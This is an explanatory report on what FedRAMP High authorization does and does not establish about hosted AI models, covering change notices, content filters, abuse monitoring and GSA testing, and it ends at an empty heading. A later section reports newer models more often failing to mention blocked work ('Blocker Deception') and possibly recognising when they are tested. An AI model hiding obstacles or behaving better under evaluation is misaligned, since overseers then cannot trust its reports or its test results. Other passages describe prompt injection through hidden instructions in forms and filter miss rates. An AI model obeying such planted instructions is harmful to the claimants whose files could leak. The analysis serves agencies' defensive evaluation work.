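Google announced High authorization for its generative AI products in March 2025. *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app* (Rison and Hin, 2025) reported it for the Gemini chatbot and the Gemini features in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs. Two days later, *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI* (Gupta and Rison, 2025) reported it for Google's AI search product and for Generative AI on Vertex AI, the platform programmers use to access Gemini models. Google has since renamed that platform Generative AI on Gemini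 Enterprise Agent Platform.

Gemini for Government, a bundle of these services for agencies, has two certifications of different classes. An official who searches the Marketplace for the product by name will find FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* record, which shows a 20x certification at Class B (formerly Low), dating from January 21, 2026. Google's overview lists FedRAMP itself as the assessor. Google Cloud restricts this version to publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, which rules out case files. The product's High status comes from the much larger Google Cloud package, which also includes it. The benefits agency has to make sure it sets up the product under the certification it needs.

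Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* explains how to do that. The agency must put everything in an Assured Workloads folder, a container in Google Cloud that enforces rules such as keeping data in the United States. Inside the folder, the agency creates a project and an application with a U.S. location, then connects the application to authorized data stores.

The folder doesn't block everything outside the authorization. Google lists features that the agency may have to switch off itself, depending on how it assesses the risk. They include a tool that bases answers on Google Search results, a memory that personalizes answers for each user, and a form of caching that stores data durably. If a caseworker asked about a claimant's rare illness with the search tool on, details of the case could reach a service the authorization doesn't cover. The agency can't switch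 off some other unauthorized features, such as connections to two of Google's database products, and Google advises training staff not to use them.

An unauthorized feature isn't necessarily more dangerous than an authorized one. In its guidance, Google permits agencies to generate images with Nano Banana under High but tells them to turn off Imagen, another of its image generators. An agency couldn't tell which tool is authorized from what the two tools do.

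### Claude on two clouds

On April 2, Anthropic announced in *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025) that agencies could use Claude for FedRAMP High workloads on Google's cloud, through an Assured Workloads folder. This covered the "complete Claude model family", including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the most capable Claude model. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, had been approved for High workloads on Amazon's cloud. It mentioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet only as a possible later addition.

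In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had High status on one cloud but not on the other. This makes sense if each provider brings models into its own certified cloud on its own schedule. It would be hard to explain if the status were a judgment on the model, because an assessment of whether the model invents filing deadlines, for example, wouldn't depend on who owned the servers. The certifications belong to Google and Amazon, not to Anthropic, which developed the model.

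If the benefits agency tried the same version of Claude on both clouds, it should expect much the same mistakes in its letters. To compare the logging, the encryption and the staff access to its case files, it would have to read two separate authorization packages. It would also have a different set of features to switch off on each cloud.

### Whether somebody tested the listed models

| Unit | Example | What the listing establishes | What it leaves open |
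|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Azure OpenAI | Microsoft's certified cloud includes the service | Which models the service offers on a given day |
| Listed model | Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock | AWS has approval to run this model at this tier in this cloud | What anybody did to examine the model |
| Product | Gemini for Government | Google's certified cloud includes the services in the bundle | Whether the agency's own setup stays within the authorization |

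Amazon's list looks the most like a set of verdicts on models, and there is some reason to read it that way. AWS handles models individually. Some wait weeks between becoming available and being approved, and some are approved at Moderate but not at High. Something must happen in that time, and it could include tests of the model.

The best evidence of what certification covers in practice is a footnote to Amazon's list of certified services, which AWS updated on November 11, 2026. It says that the certification for Bedrock's serverless models (those AWS runs so that customers don't have to manage servers) "includes secure transmission, execution environment, access controls, encryption, and monitoring capabilities". All of these concern the system around the model. The word "includes" means the list may not be complete, but AWS would probably have mentioned testing the models for accuracy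 or resistance to hidden instructions if it had done so.

The status page's separate columns for the ordinary regions and GovCloud support the same reading. When a model is marked in the first column but not the second, the difference lies in the cloud, because the model is as likely to misread a psychiatric evaluation on one set of AWS servers as on the other.

Google states its criteria more openly. Its guidance allows agencies to use its built-in, ready-to-run models if they are generally available rather than in preview, can be reached through U.S. data centers, and support Google's commitments about where data stays. None of these conditions concerns accuracy, so a model that fabricates citations could meet all three. For models that customers deploy themselves, Google takes responsibility for its servers and software containers but "doesn't validate the compliance status" of the deployment.

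The eight-week wait in 2026 may have been mostly for a security review of Mantle, the new inference engine that runs all the models AWS announced in June, rather than for the models themselves. An inference engine is the software that loads a model and generates its replies. AWS had launched Mantle only in the preceding months, and because a new engine handles every prompt in readable form, it would need a review whichever models ran on it. This is a guess, but an agency could check it, because AWS lets agency customers request its notices of significant changes. FedRAMP gives adding models to an approved AI service as an example of such a change.

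AWS counts the generally available features of a certified service as in scope unless it specifically excludes them, and has them reviewed and tested "at the next opportunity for assessment". A feature can therefore be in scope before an assessor has looked at it. AWS doesn't say whether this applies to models, and its separate list of models suggests that it handles them differently.

So a model's listing is reasonable evidence that the provider has brought the model's hosting under its security controls, but not that anyone tested the model's behavior.

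### How the companies described it

Microsoft usually says that a service is "approved as a service within" an authorization. This is the most careful wording, because it makes clear that the authorization belongs to a cloud and that the service was added to it. Google was also exact when it launched Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud said "includes FedRAMP High-authorized security and compliance features".

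AWS's *Accelerating government innovation*, a blog post about the 2025 approvals, described "authorizations for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama AI foundation models", which could easily lead someone new to FedRAMP to conclude that the government had examined Claude and Llama. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data*, a news report on the same post, described authorizations that allow agencies to use the models in high-sensitivity environments, which is closer to the record. AWS also called itself the first provider to reach this point. That is true only of the combination of High with the Defense Department's Levels 4 and 5, because Claude already had High and Level 2 on Google's cloud.

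In the same post, AWS wrote that agencies could automate decisions that had taken thousands of hours of staff time "while maintaining compliance with security protocols". That may be strictly true, but complying with security protocols doesn't make the decisions correct. Our benefits agency could follow every security protocol it has and still get a third of its automated claims decisions wrong.

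Anthropic's June 2025 headline referred only to "Claude", but the text beneath it named two models. An official who read only the headline might have assumed that "Claude" included Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Google announced its FedRAMP authorizations alongside other kinds of claims. Rison and Hin wrote that the authorization added to Gemini's existing certifications, the last of which was ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI work. Their next sentence begins with "It certifies" and states that Google has developed and maintained Gemini responsibly, with appropriate ethical considerations. "It" must mean ISO 42001, but a hurried reader could take it to mean FedRAMP, which has no requirement about ethics. The sentence overstates even what ISO 42001 covers, which is management systems. In their post about High authorization for Vertex AI, Gupta and Rison also wrote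 that the platform reduces the risk of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and "ensures fact checking". The authorization doesn't support either claim.

In a more recent example, AWS told agencies in a 2026 blog post that their applications inherit the "service and model compliance" of GovCloud. In federal security work, inheriting means relying on the provider's evidence for the controls it operates, which is legitimate and saves a lot of effort. But "model compliance" sounds like a property of the model, and in the same post AWS recommends xAI's Grok for financial and legal questions "where accuracy is non-negotiable". The evidence an agency inherits covers encryption and access, not Grok's accuracy. AWS does direct readers to its documentation to find out which models are authorized at which level.

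### The models on offer now

All three providers have replaced or added models since their first announcements, and the basis for a new model's High status differs from cloud to cloud.

In April 2026, Microsoft was offering GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, in Azure Government. It added GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on September 9, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Microsoft referred to rigorous security and compliance requirements in that announcement but didn't mention FedRAMP. This most likely means that the service's authorization covers any OpenAI model Microsoft adds to it.

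That reading is less plausible for the Foundry Agent Service, which lets agencies build agents that use tools and data. Microsoft introduced the service to Azure Government in the same post. It isn't on Microsoft's list of audited services, but that list is eleven months older than the post. To build its chatbot with the agent service, the benefits agency would need evidence newer than the list.

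In GovCloud, an available model is still not necessarily an approved one. In its newsletter for late June, AWS (2026) reported High approval for the seven OpenAI and Nvidia models but described Claude Opus 4.8 only as available. In October, AWS (2026) also announced Grok 4.7 only as available. Either may have gained approval since its release, which can be checked in AWS's list of models.

Google's current guidance has a table of 21 built-in models (eight Gemini models and 13 versions of Claude). The table also covers several defense and law-enforcement regimes, so an agency has to check the FedRAMP High column.

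| Cloud | Some recent models | Basis for High status |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Government | GPT-5.1; GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Authorization of Azure OpenAI as a service |
| AWS GovCloud | GPT-5.4, OpenAI's open-weight models, Nemotron | Approval that AWS announced in June 2026 |
| AWS GovCloud | Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.7 | None in the release announcements |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 | Google's table of built-in models |

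The models in the early announcements are being retired. Microsoft planned to withdraw the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from Azure Government on March 31, 2026. It then planned to retire the last remaining version on October 1 and recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement. If Microsoft kept to that schedule, the authorization is still in place, but GPT-4o, the only model Microsoft named in the 2024 headline, is no longer available in Azure Government.

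## What happens when the model is changed

Azure OpenAI can stop offering GPT-4o and keep its authorization because FedRAMP lets providers change a certified service without recertifying it. How much warning agencies get depends on how the provider classifies the change.

### How providers classify a change

FedRAMP's current rules, set out in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), apply only to significant changes. FedRAMP has long used NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". This definition leaves out many changes to a language model's behavior. If a provider adjusts its model and the only effect is that the chatbot misstates appeal deadlines more often, the provider could reasonably conclude that the change is not significant and that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

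The provider determines which type of significant change it is making. Moving the service to a different certification class requires a new assessment. Routine recurring changes, such as adding server capacity or installing ordinary patches, need no notice, and FedRAMP discourages providers from sending one. A change is transformative if, for example, it alters the service's risk profile or gives customers significantly different security work to do. All other significant changes are adaptive, which FedRAMP describes as a frequent and normal part of improving a service, typically without significant new security risks.

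FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a draft from May 2025, made the provider "solely responsible" for choosing each change's category and said the provider need not consult an assessor about adaptive changes. The final rules still leave the evaluation to the provider, which must keep records of it and show them to FedRAMP on request. Providers have some incentive to call a change adaptive, since a transformative one means waiting at least six weeks. In October 2026 FedRAMP linked the evaluation to CM-4, the control on analyzing the impact of changes, which gives assessors a reason to look at the records too.

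### Adding a newer model

Suppose the benefits agency's provider adds a newer model to an already approved AI service. Prompts will travel over the same connections to the same servers and logs. FedRAMP gives this as an example of an adaptive change, as long as the provider adds the model "without exposing federal customer data to new services".

The provider installs the new model, checks that existing functions and security settings still work, and then has 10 business days to notify its agency customers. If it finishes on Monday, March 1, 2027, the notice is due by March 15. An application that requests a fixed version of a model keeps using that version until the agency switches. But if an application instead requests a general name that the provider redirects to the newest model, caseworkers could send two weeks of letters before anyone tells the agency that a different model drafted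 them.

The notice must describe the change, the reason for it and its impact on customers, and explain why the provider put it in that category. It must also include the plan for checking the affected controls, a copy of the business or security impact analysis, the name of the person who approved the change, and any new risks or vulnerabilities the provider identified. FedRAMP doesn't require results from tests of the model's accuracy or honesty. The closest requirement is the summary of customer impact, which a provider could use to warn that the new model refuses more requests or writes longer letters. Providers may also add other information they consider relevant, such as the developer's system card, which reports the developer's own tests of the model.

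Because of the condition about new services, the example would no longer fit if the newer model ran only on its developer's servers, or came with a search tool that sent parts of a case file to another company. FedRAMP's list of transformative changes includes a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as one that integrates a new third-party service.

The rules are less clear about updates to an existing model. Routine changes include code that applies "normal fixes and improvements" in a regular development cycle. Replacing all the weights seems too large a change to fit that description, but revising the standing instructions or retuning a content filter might fit. Either could noticeably change what the chatbot writes, and if it counted as routine, the agency would receive no notice.

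### Training on federal data

In the second case, the provider trains its next model on the prompts and documents that agencies have sent it. It might keep the same data centers and encryption, but it would be using the case files for a new purpose. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a claimant's psychiatric evaluation could conceivably appear in another customer's session, and the access controls on the original file would not prevent it. FedRAMP lists training on federal customer data as a transformative change.

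| Deadline | Adding a model (adaptive) | Training on federal data (transformative) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 business days before starting | No notice | Initial plans and likely security impacts |
| At least 10 business days before starting | No notice | Final plans |
| Within 5 business days after finishing | No notice yet | Notice of completion, with updated information |
| Within 10 business days after finishing | Notice, with any new risks | No further notice |
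| Within 5 business days after completing verification | No separate notice | Any new risks, and the security assessment report if there is one |
| Within 30 business days after finishing | No set deadline | Updated user guides and similar documents |

The final rules also recommend that an outside assessor review the plan beforehand if the security decisions need human judgment, but normally nobody outside the company has to agree to the change. An earlier draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* from April 2025, would have barred providers from going ahead with a transformative change until they had discussed it at two monthly meetings and an assessor had agreed.

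The benefits agency therefore has about six weeks to object, stop sending case files or withdraw its ATO. It doesn't get a veto under these rules, and leaving the service may not protect files the provider already holds. A contract that forbids training would protect the agency much better than advance notice. The April 2025 draft said it did not override agreements in which an agency had set additional requirements.

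In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change before supplying the notices and any appropriate assessment, so it could replace a dangerously flawed model immediately. But FedRAMP can require a provider to delay changes or seek approval for them as a condition of a formal corrective action plan or another agreement.

### Why FedRAMP ended prior approval

Under the earlier process, FedRAMP already classified adding a model as an adaptive change and training on federal data as a transformative one, but the official responsible for an agency's ATO had to review and approve both.

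To add a model, the provider would first meet that official and present a security impact analysis. It would then write a formal request and have an assessor draw up a test plan. Once the official approved both, the provider would make the change, the assessor would test it, and the official would review the results. If the results were unacceptable, the official could have the provider fix the problem or return to the previous version. For small adaptive changes, the official could accept a letter from the assessor instead of the full plan and report. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, the provider had to give 30 days' notice, and an agency could suspend or revoke the authorization of a provider that failed to request approval.

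FedRAMP lifted the permission requirement in February 2026, when it opened the notification process to providers generally as an optional alternative. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that companies would no longer need the government's permission to improve their own services "just because they have a government customer". According to the announcement, this need had been one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions of cloud services. FedRAMP also wanted agencies to get new capabilities without undue delay and with less work. The FedRAMP Board voted to support wide adoption.

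FedRAMP had made the argument at greater length in the April 2025 draft, calling the approval process a "devastating bottleneck" that raised costs, discouraged agencies from sponsoring services and weakened security by holding back improvements. It also argued that no single agency should be able to block an improvement to a service that other agencies share.

That last argument is especially strong for hosted models. If a provider's list of models grows as quickly as Amazon's has, a sponsoring official could face a new request every few weeks, and every other agency on the service would have to wait for the decision. Meanwhile, they would be using an older model that may make more mistakes or be easier to manipulate. The argument about separate government clouds is weaker because some of them exist for other reasons. For instance, faster approvals would not remove GovCloud's rule that U.S.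 citizens must operate it.

For existing Rev5 services, the notification rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1. In the meantime, an agency has to ask its provider which process it follows. Neither the rules nor the February announcement identifies the providers that have switched.

The old process did not test whether a new model wrote accurate letters. The assessor considered the change's effect on functionality as well as security, but the official ultimately had to decide whether the system's security had suffered, so a model that got more deadlines wrong could have passed. Agencies did lose the chance to ask about such errors before the provider made the change, and the power to refuse it.

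### What carries over to the new model

The case for the adaptive rule is that most of the security evidence still applies after the model changes. The software that rejects expired credentials, encrypts case files and keeps customers' sessions apart works the same way whichever model generates the reply. Once an assessor has tested it, repeating all of those tests for every model would be expensive, and agencies would learn little. Giving notice after the change is reasonable as long as the data stays within the same services and the provider checks its settings afterward.

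Prompt injection is a partial exception. If the new model is more likely to follow instructions hidden in a claimant's form, and the agency has given it access to other claimants' files, a leak is more likely even though the data takes the same path as before. The provider must report any new risk it identifies, but it may not have looked for this one, and it may not know which files the agency's application can open.

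The rule offers much less reassurance about the rest of the model's behavior, which can improve in some ways and get worse in others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem in a section and calls it "Blocker Deception".

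A developer ran these two tests on its own models, so they are not evidence about any model in a FedRAMP High environment. They also can't establish how often new models get worse at reporting problems. But they do show that a newer model can be less reliable in some respects than an older one from the same developer.

After a change like this, the benefits agency's chatbot would be less likely to report that 50 of a caseworker's 200 files wouldn't open, but also less likely to do something it shouldn't, such as emailing a claimant without permission. An agency that uses the chatbot mainly to send messages might prefer the new model, while one that relies on it for complete reviews might be better off with the old one.

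OpenAI also reported that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. An agency that builds its own application on a model shouldn't assume that it gets those instructions, and may have to write and test its own.

The developer's tests may become less informative from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than it does at work. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. The scores alone don't establish this, since the models may simply behave alike. The risk of misleading tests is still a good reason for an agency to try a new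 model on its own files, including some that won't open, rather than rely on the developer's results.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* expects officials who authorize a service to account for the risk that the provider will change it. An official who signs an ATO after trying one model therefore also accepts that the provider may offer others later. The provider must keep 12 months of its notices available, so before signing, the official can at least check how often the provider has reported adding a model and plan to repeat the agency's own tests about that often.

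## Whether the misuse safeguards were assessed

Replacing a model can also change which requests it refuses, such as a request for a fake agency email that asks claimants for their bank passwords. Different organizations are responsible for the safeguards that could stop such a request, whether it comes from an employee or someone with a stolen login.

The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so the model keeps its tendency to refuse on any cloud that runs it. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a blog post for public-sector customers, explains that refusals differ between model families and even between versions within a family.

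The provider may filter prompts and replies. A filter is typically a smaller model that scores each prompt or reply for categories such as violence, and the user gets an error message if the score passes a threshold. Abuse monitoring covers a longer period and detects patterns across many requests, such as 300 password emails in an afternoon. The provider can then question the customer or suspend its account. The agency's settings determine how strict the filters are and, on some services, whether they run.

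### Filters and their default settings

| Service | On from the start | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm on prompts and replies; a filter for attempts to override the model's rules; checks for protected text and code | Adjust thresholds and add filters; remove the four main filters only with Microsoft's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | Automated abuse detection, including a check for images of child sexual abuse | Build a filter with Guardrails and attach it to requests |
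| Gemini on Google Cloud | Fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information | Turn on filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content; buy Model Armor, a separate filtering service |

On Azure, Microsoft sets the four main filters to block content it rates medium or high severity. The password email might well get past them, because a polite message asking for bank details isn't hateful, violent, sexual or about self-harm. The main obstacle would then be the model's own training. Microsoft trained and tested these four filters in eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in others, such as Vietnamese, and tells customers to run their own tests in all cases.

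Azure's filter for instructions hidden in documents is optional, according to Microsoft, and it works only on text that the agency's application has marked as a document. A programmer can also override the deployment's filter settings for a single request by choosing a different set of filters. An official who checks only the deployment's settings could therefore be wrong about which filters applied to some requests. In Azure Government the content filters are also on by default, and Microsoft has a separate application form for agencies that want to modify them.

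On Bedrock, the agency has to set up more of the safeguards itself. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes safeguards that the customer configures, tests and attaches to its requests. They include filters of adjustable strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The agency could also define a forbidden topic, such as requests for claimants' bank details, which would suit the password email better than any of Azure's four main filters. It could mask Social Security numbers or check whether a summary is faithful to the case file. None of these safeguards apply unless someone sets up a guardrail. AWS lists only model availability and certification status as differences for Bedrock in GovCloud, so the commercial defaults probably apply there too.

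Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but elsewhere gives a medium threshold as the default for one programming method, so an agency should set the thresholds explicitly. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, these filters screen replies but not prompts, and the default configuration is for work where nobody expects malicious input. A benefits agency that accepts uploaded forms from the public should expect malicious input. The fixed filter for personal information could also block too much, such as a letter that properly includes the claimant's own Social Security number.

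An agency that switches from Gemini to Claude on Google Cloud also switches safety filters. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Claude comes with Anthropic's own filters, and Google adds a separate check for images of child sexual abuse.

### What "approved" means for a filter

Amazon's approval of Guardrails means the certified GovCloud environment includes this filtering software. When Guardrails screens a psychiatric evaluation, the text has the same kinds of encryption, access controls and logging as the rest of the request. This matters because a filter has to read everything it screens, and an agency shouldn't send case files to one outside the assessed environment.

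An assessor could confirm that only the agency's administrators can change its guardrail, that the service logs each change, and that every connection is encrypted, all without testing whether the filter catches the password email. The results would be the same whether the filter caught 95% of harmful prompts or 5%. AWS gave no detection rate when it announced the approval. A single rate wouldn't have meant much, because each customer chooses which categories to filter and how strictly. One agency might block any mention of a weapon while another only masks phone numbers, and both would be using the approved feature.

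An assessor might still have measured misuse detection under a broader control, such as the one on specialized assessments, and the result would then be in the authorization package. A little public evidence suggests otherwise, at least for Microsoft. In a guide for agencies, Microsoft matches its government AI services to FedRAMP controls on identity, logging, encryption and system monitoring, but doesn't mention content filters or abuse monitoring. The guide is advice to customers, not a record of an assessment, but Microsoft would probably have mentioned filters if they had been a significant part of the assessment.

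Two approved components may not work together. AWS offers OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in GovCloud, where both GPT-5.4 and Guardrails have High approval. But AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists GPT-5.4 among the models that don't support Guardrails. According to the same page, Guardrails also doesn't support the access point for Mantle, the engine AWS uses to run GPT-5.4. If a model doesn't support Guardrails, a request that includes a guardrail fails with an error but succeeds without it, so a programmer might remove the guardrail. The agency can still send the text to Guardrails separately, but it has to build that step itself. Features vary by region, so it should also check whether the restriction applies in GovCloud.

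Google Cloud lists its Model Armor filter as authorized for FedRAMP High, but the Defense Department is still reviewing it for Impact Level 4, so Google tells customers at that level to turn it off. They lose a safeguard because the review of its hosting isn't finished, even though the filter detects attacks as well for them as for anyone else.

### How well filters work

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tested three open-weight filters on about 46,500 texts from 13 public datasets. The texts included harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's rules, hidden instructions and ordinary questions. Each had a label for whether a filter should flag it, and the researchers compared each filter's decisions with these labels.

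| Filter | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 49% | 6% |

The miss rates are probably this high partly because several of the datasets consist of hidden instructions, which some general-purpose filters aren't designed to detect. Filters can do far better on narrower material. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several on medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful questions, with almost no false alarms. An official who knows only that "content filtering" is on can't tell which of these filters theirs resembles.

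None of these is the standard filter on Azure or Bedrock. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested those two providers' filters, including on prompts that a filter should let through. It reported F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, with higher being better. On a public collection of role-play prompts, Azure's filter scored 0.995 and Bedrock's scored 0.112, although Bedrock's scored at least 0.95 on two other collections of ordinary prompts. Bedrock's filter may have flagged harmless role-play instructions as attempts at manipulation. Both filters may have changed since April 2025, and a different guardrail configuration could have given a different result.

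The models' own refusals can also be weak. *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested whether hosted models would alter medical notes. This matters to a benefits agency because claimants submit such notes as evidence. The researchers supplied the notes as images, PDFs or plain text, and described the documents and the request in four ways. OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 refused 2.3% to 3.8% of requests, depending on the description. Document format affected refusal rates more than the description did, though how much varied by provider.

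### Misses and false alarms at an agency

Even a fairly accurate filter makes many mistakes when misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented volumes, that an agency's staff send 100,000 prompts a month and 100 of them are real attempts at misuse. A strict filter misses 10% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 9% of ordinary prompts. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 filters, reported rates close to these for one of the better filters. A lenient filter misses half of the attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary prompts.

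| Illustrative month | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse blocked | 90 | 50 |
| Misuse missed | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary prompts blocked | 8,991 | 999 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are misuse | 1% | 5% |

The strict filter would block about 450 of caseworkers' ordinary prompts every working day, and a reviewer would have to read about 100 blocked prompts to find one real attempt. The agency would probably loosen the filter within a week. The lenient filter would interrupt caseworkers less, but the password email has an even chance of getting through.

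The false alarms could be much rarer in practice, since researchers often test with harmless prompts that look harmful, and most letters about appeal deadlines don't look harmful. But a benefits agency's files also describe suicide attempts, assaults and abuse. Microsoft's severity scale treats medical discussion of these subjects as safe, which should reduce false alarms. AWS, however, acknowledges in its post for public-sector customers that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need. One of its examples is a healthcare provider processing crisis intervention notes.

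### Who may read flagged prompts

A person who reads a flagged prompt can tell whether a caseworker was committing fraud or drafting a warning about it, and also sees any part of the case file that was in the prompt.

On Azure's commercial cloud, software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and replies for review. AI models do most of the reviewing. Microsoft employees can read flagged material when necessary, one request at a time, from secured workstations, with a manager's approval. OpenAI has no access. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for modified monitoring, under which Microsoft doesn't store prompts for human review, though automated review may continue. Microsoft cautions that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review.

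Azure Government has only some of the abuse-monitoring features, and Microsoft doesn't specify which are missing. It makes the agency responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect misuse. Microsoft stated on an older page that no Azure OpenAI feature in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. Human review depends on stored prompts, so it was probably missing then. The agency gets better confidentiality than a commercial customer with the default settings, but it has to do more of the work of catching the password emails.

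Amazon's operators generally have no access to prompts, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes exceptions for certain models. For OpenAI's models, other than the open-weight ones, Amazon keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may read what the software flags.

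Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the Fable models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, an account that forbids retention can't use them but can use Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS retains nothing. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts with Anthropic, but AWS now does the review itself and shares nothing. InfoQ (2026) described a policy that an organization can use to block retention in all its accounts, with exceptions for approved uses. Under the abuse-detection terms, some customers are exempt from retention for Fable 5 and 5.1, but only through December 31, 2026, so an official who relied on the exemption in an ATO should check the terms again in January.

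On Google's cloud, the logging of prompts depends on the agency's contract as well as its settings. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and let authorized employees read them, but it exempts customers with a Master Agreement by default. For outside models that it designates "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Fable, it normally logs all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer can run automated checks on them. Customers who use Fable 5 must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. Google includes Fable 5 in its table of models for government work. If the sharing applies inside the agency's Assured Workloads folder, Anthropic would hold the text of any case file sent to the model, so the agency should find out before sending one.

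If the provider stores no prompts, a dishonest employee can't browse them and an intruder can't steal them, but the provider is also less likely to notice misuse and less able to judge what it notices. FedRAMP's evidence mainly covers confidentiality. An assessor can test who is able to open stored prompts, but the controls don't require the provider to catch a minimum share of misuse.

Faulkner and colleagues mainly wanted to ease this conflict. In the same experiments that measured the three filters, they had a second model estimate whether each filter decision was right, so that no person would have to read the prompts. For Granite Guardian, the best version judged 84% of the decisions correctly, compared with 58% for simply trusting the filter. When the second model could see only a scrambled fingerprint of each text, its accuracy ranged from slightly worse than trusting the filter to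 about three percentage points better.

It is simpler for the agency to log the prompts itself, since its application already handles them. Staff who are already allowed to see the case files can then review the flagged requests, so the provider needs no additional access.

### What the agency has to measure itself

Product documentation describes how a service is supposed to work, and the studies above tested open filters and commercial services. Neither can show how the agency's chatbot will respond to the password email after administrators adjust the thresholds and programmers write the standing instructions. A lack of reported misuse in government clouds wouldn't show this either, since a provider that can't read prompts may not know about misuse.

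The agency could collect several hundred typical prompts, including some that contain psychiatric evaluations, add invented attempts at misuse, and run them through the finished application. In its post on blocked content, AWS suggests recording how often the model completes the task, which subjects trigger refusals, whether the answers are useful, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. Microsoft advises customers to measure again after changing a filter.

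A test of this size can reveal a bad filter more easily than it can confirm a good one. If the application stops all 100 invented attempts, the true miss rate for similar attempts could still be about 3%, and real attackers may try something the agency's staff didn't think of.

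## What government tests of model behavior have found

Two federal bodies already do this kind of testing on a larger scale than an agency would for its own chatbot. GSA, which also runs FedRAMP, has reviewed models before letting federal employees use them, but those reviews are separate from FedRAMP certification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, measures what leading models can do and how easily an attacker can misdirect them.

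### How GSA reviews a family of models

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the reviews in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves models by "family", such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. A safety team tests each family, and a safety board decides whether the results meet its standards. The team has representatives from the agency's key offices, according to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*. The tests cover performance, resistance to attack and harmful output such as hate speech. Whitman also wanted to know whether the models work as well as their makers tell agencies they do.

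His team tests a model with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an application sends along with each question), with an ordinary one, and with what Whitman called a negative one. For a benefits chatbot, the ordinary prompt might tell the model to explain the law accurately, and the negative one might tell it to find a reason to deny every claim. If a model writes abusive letters under all three conditions, the problem is in the model itself. If it does so only with the negative prompt, the agency mainly needs ordinary access controls on who can edit the instructions.

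Some of GSA's testing method may be public. FedScoop found a testing tool called ViolentUTF on GitHub, in projects by a user affiliated with GSA. Its guide covers testing language models for toxicity and misinformation. GSA didn't answer questions about whether it also used other tools. The code gives a fair idea of the kind of test GSA can run, but it doesn't show which tests a given model took or what score it needed to pass.

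GSA accessed the models from its own infrastructure through Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. This makes its results more useful to the benefits agency, which would probably use the same cloud services.

GSA has since changed at least the names. In October 2026 it described an "SI Governance Board" that makes the decisions and an oversight committee that writes a risk rubric and handles proposed uses.

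### GSA's two findings on Grok

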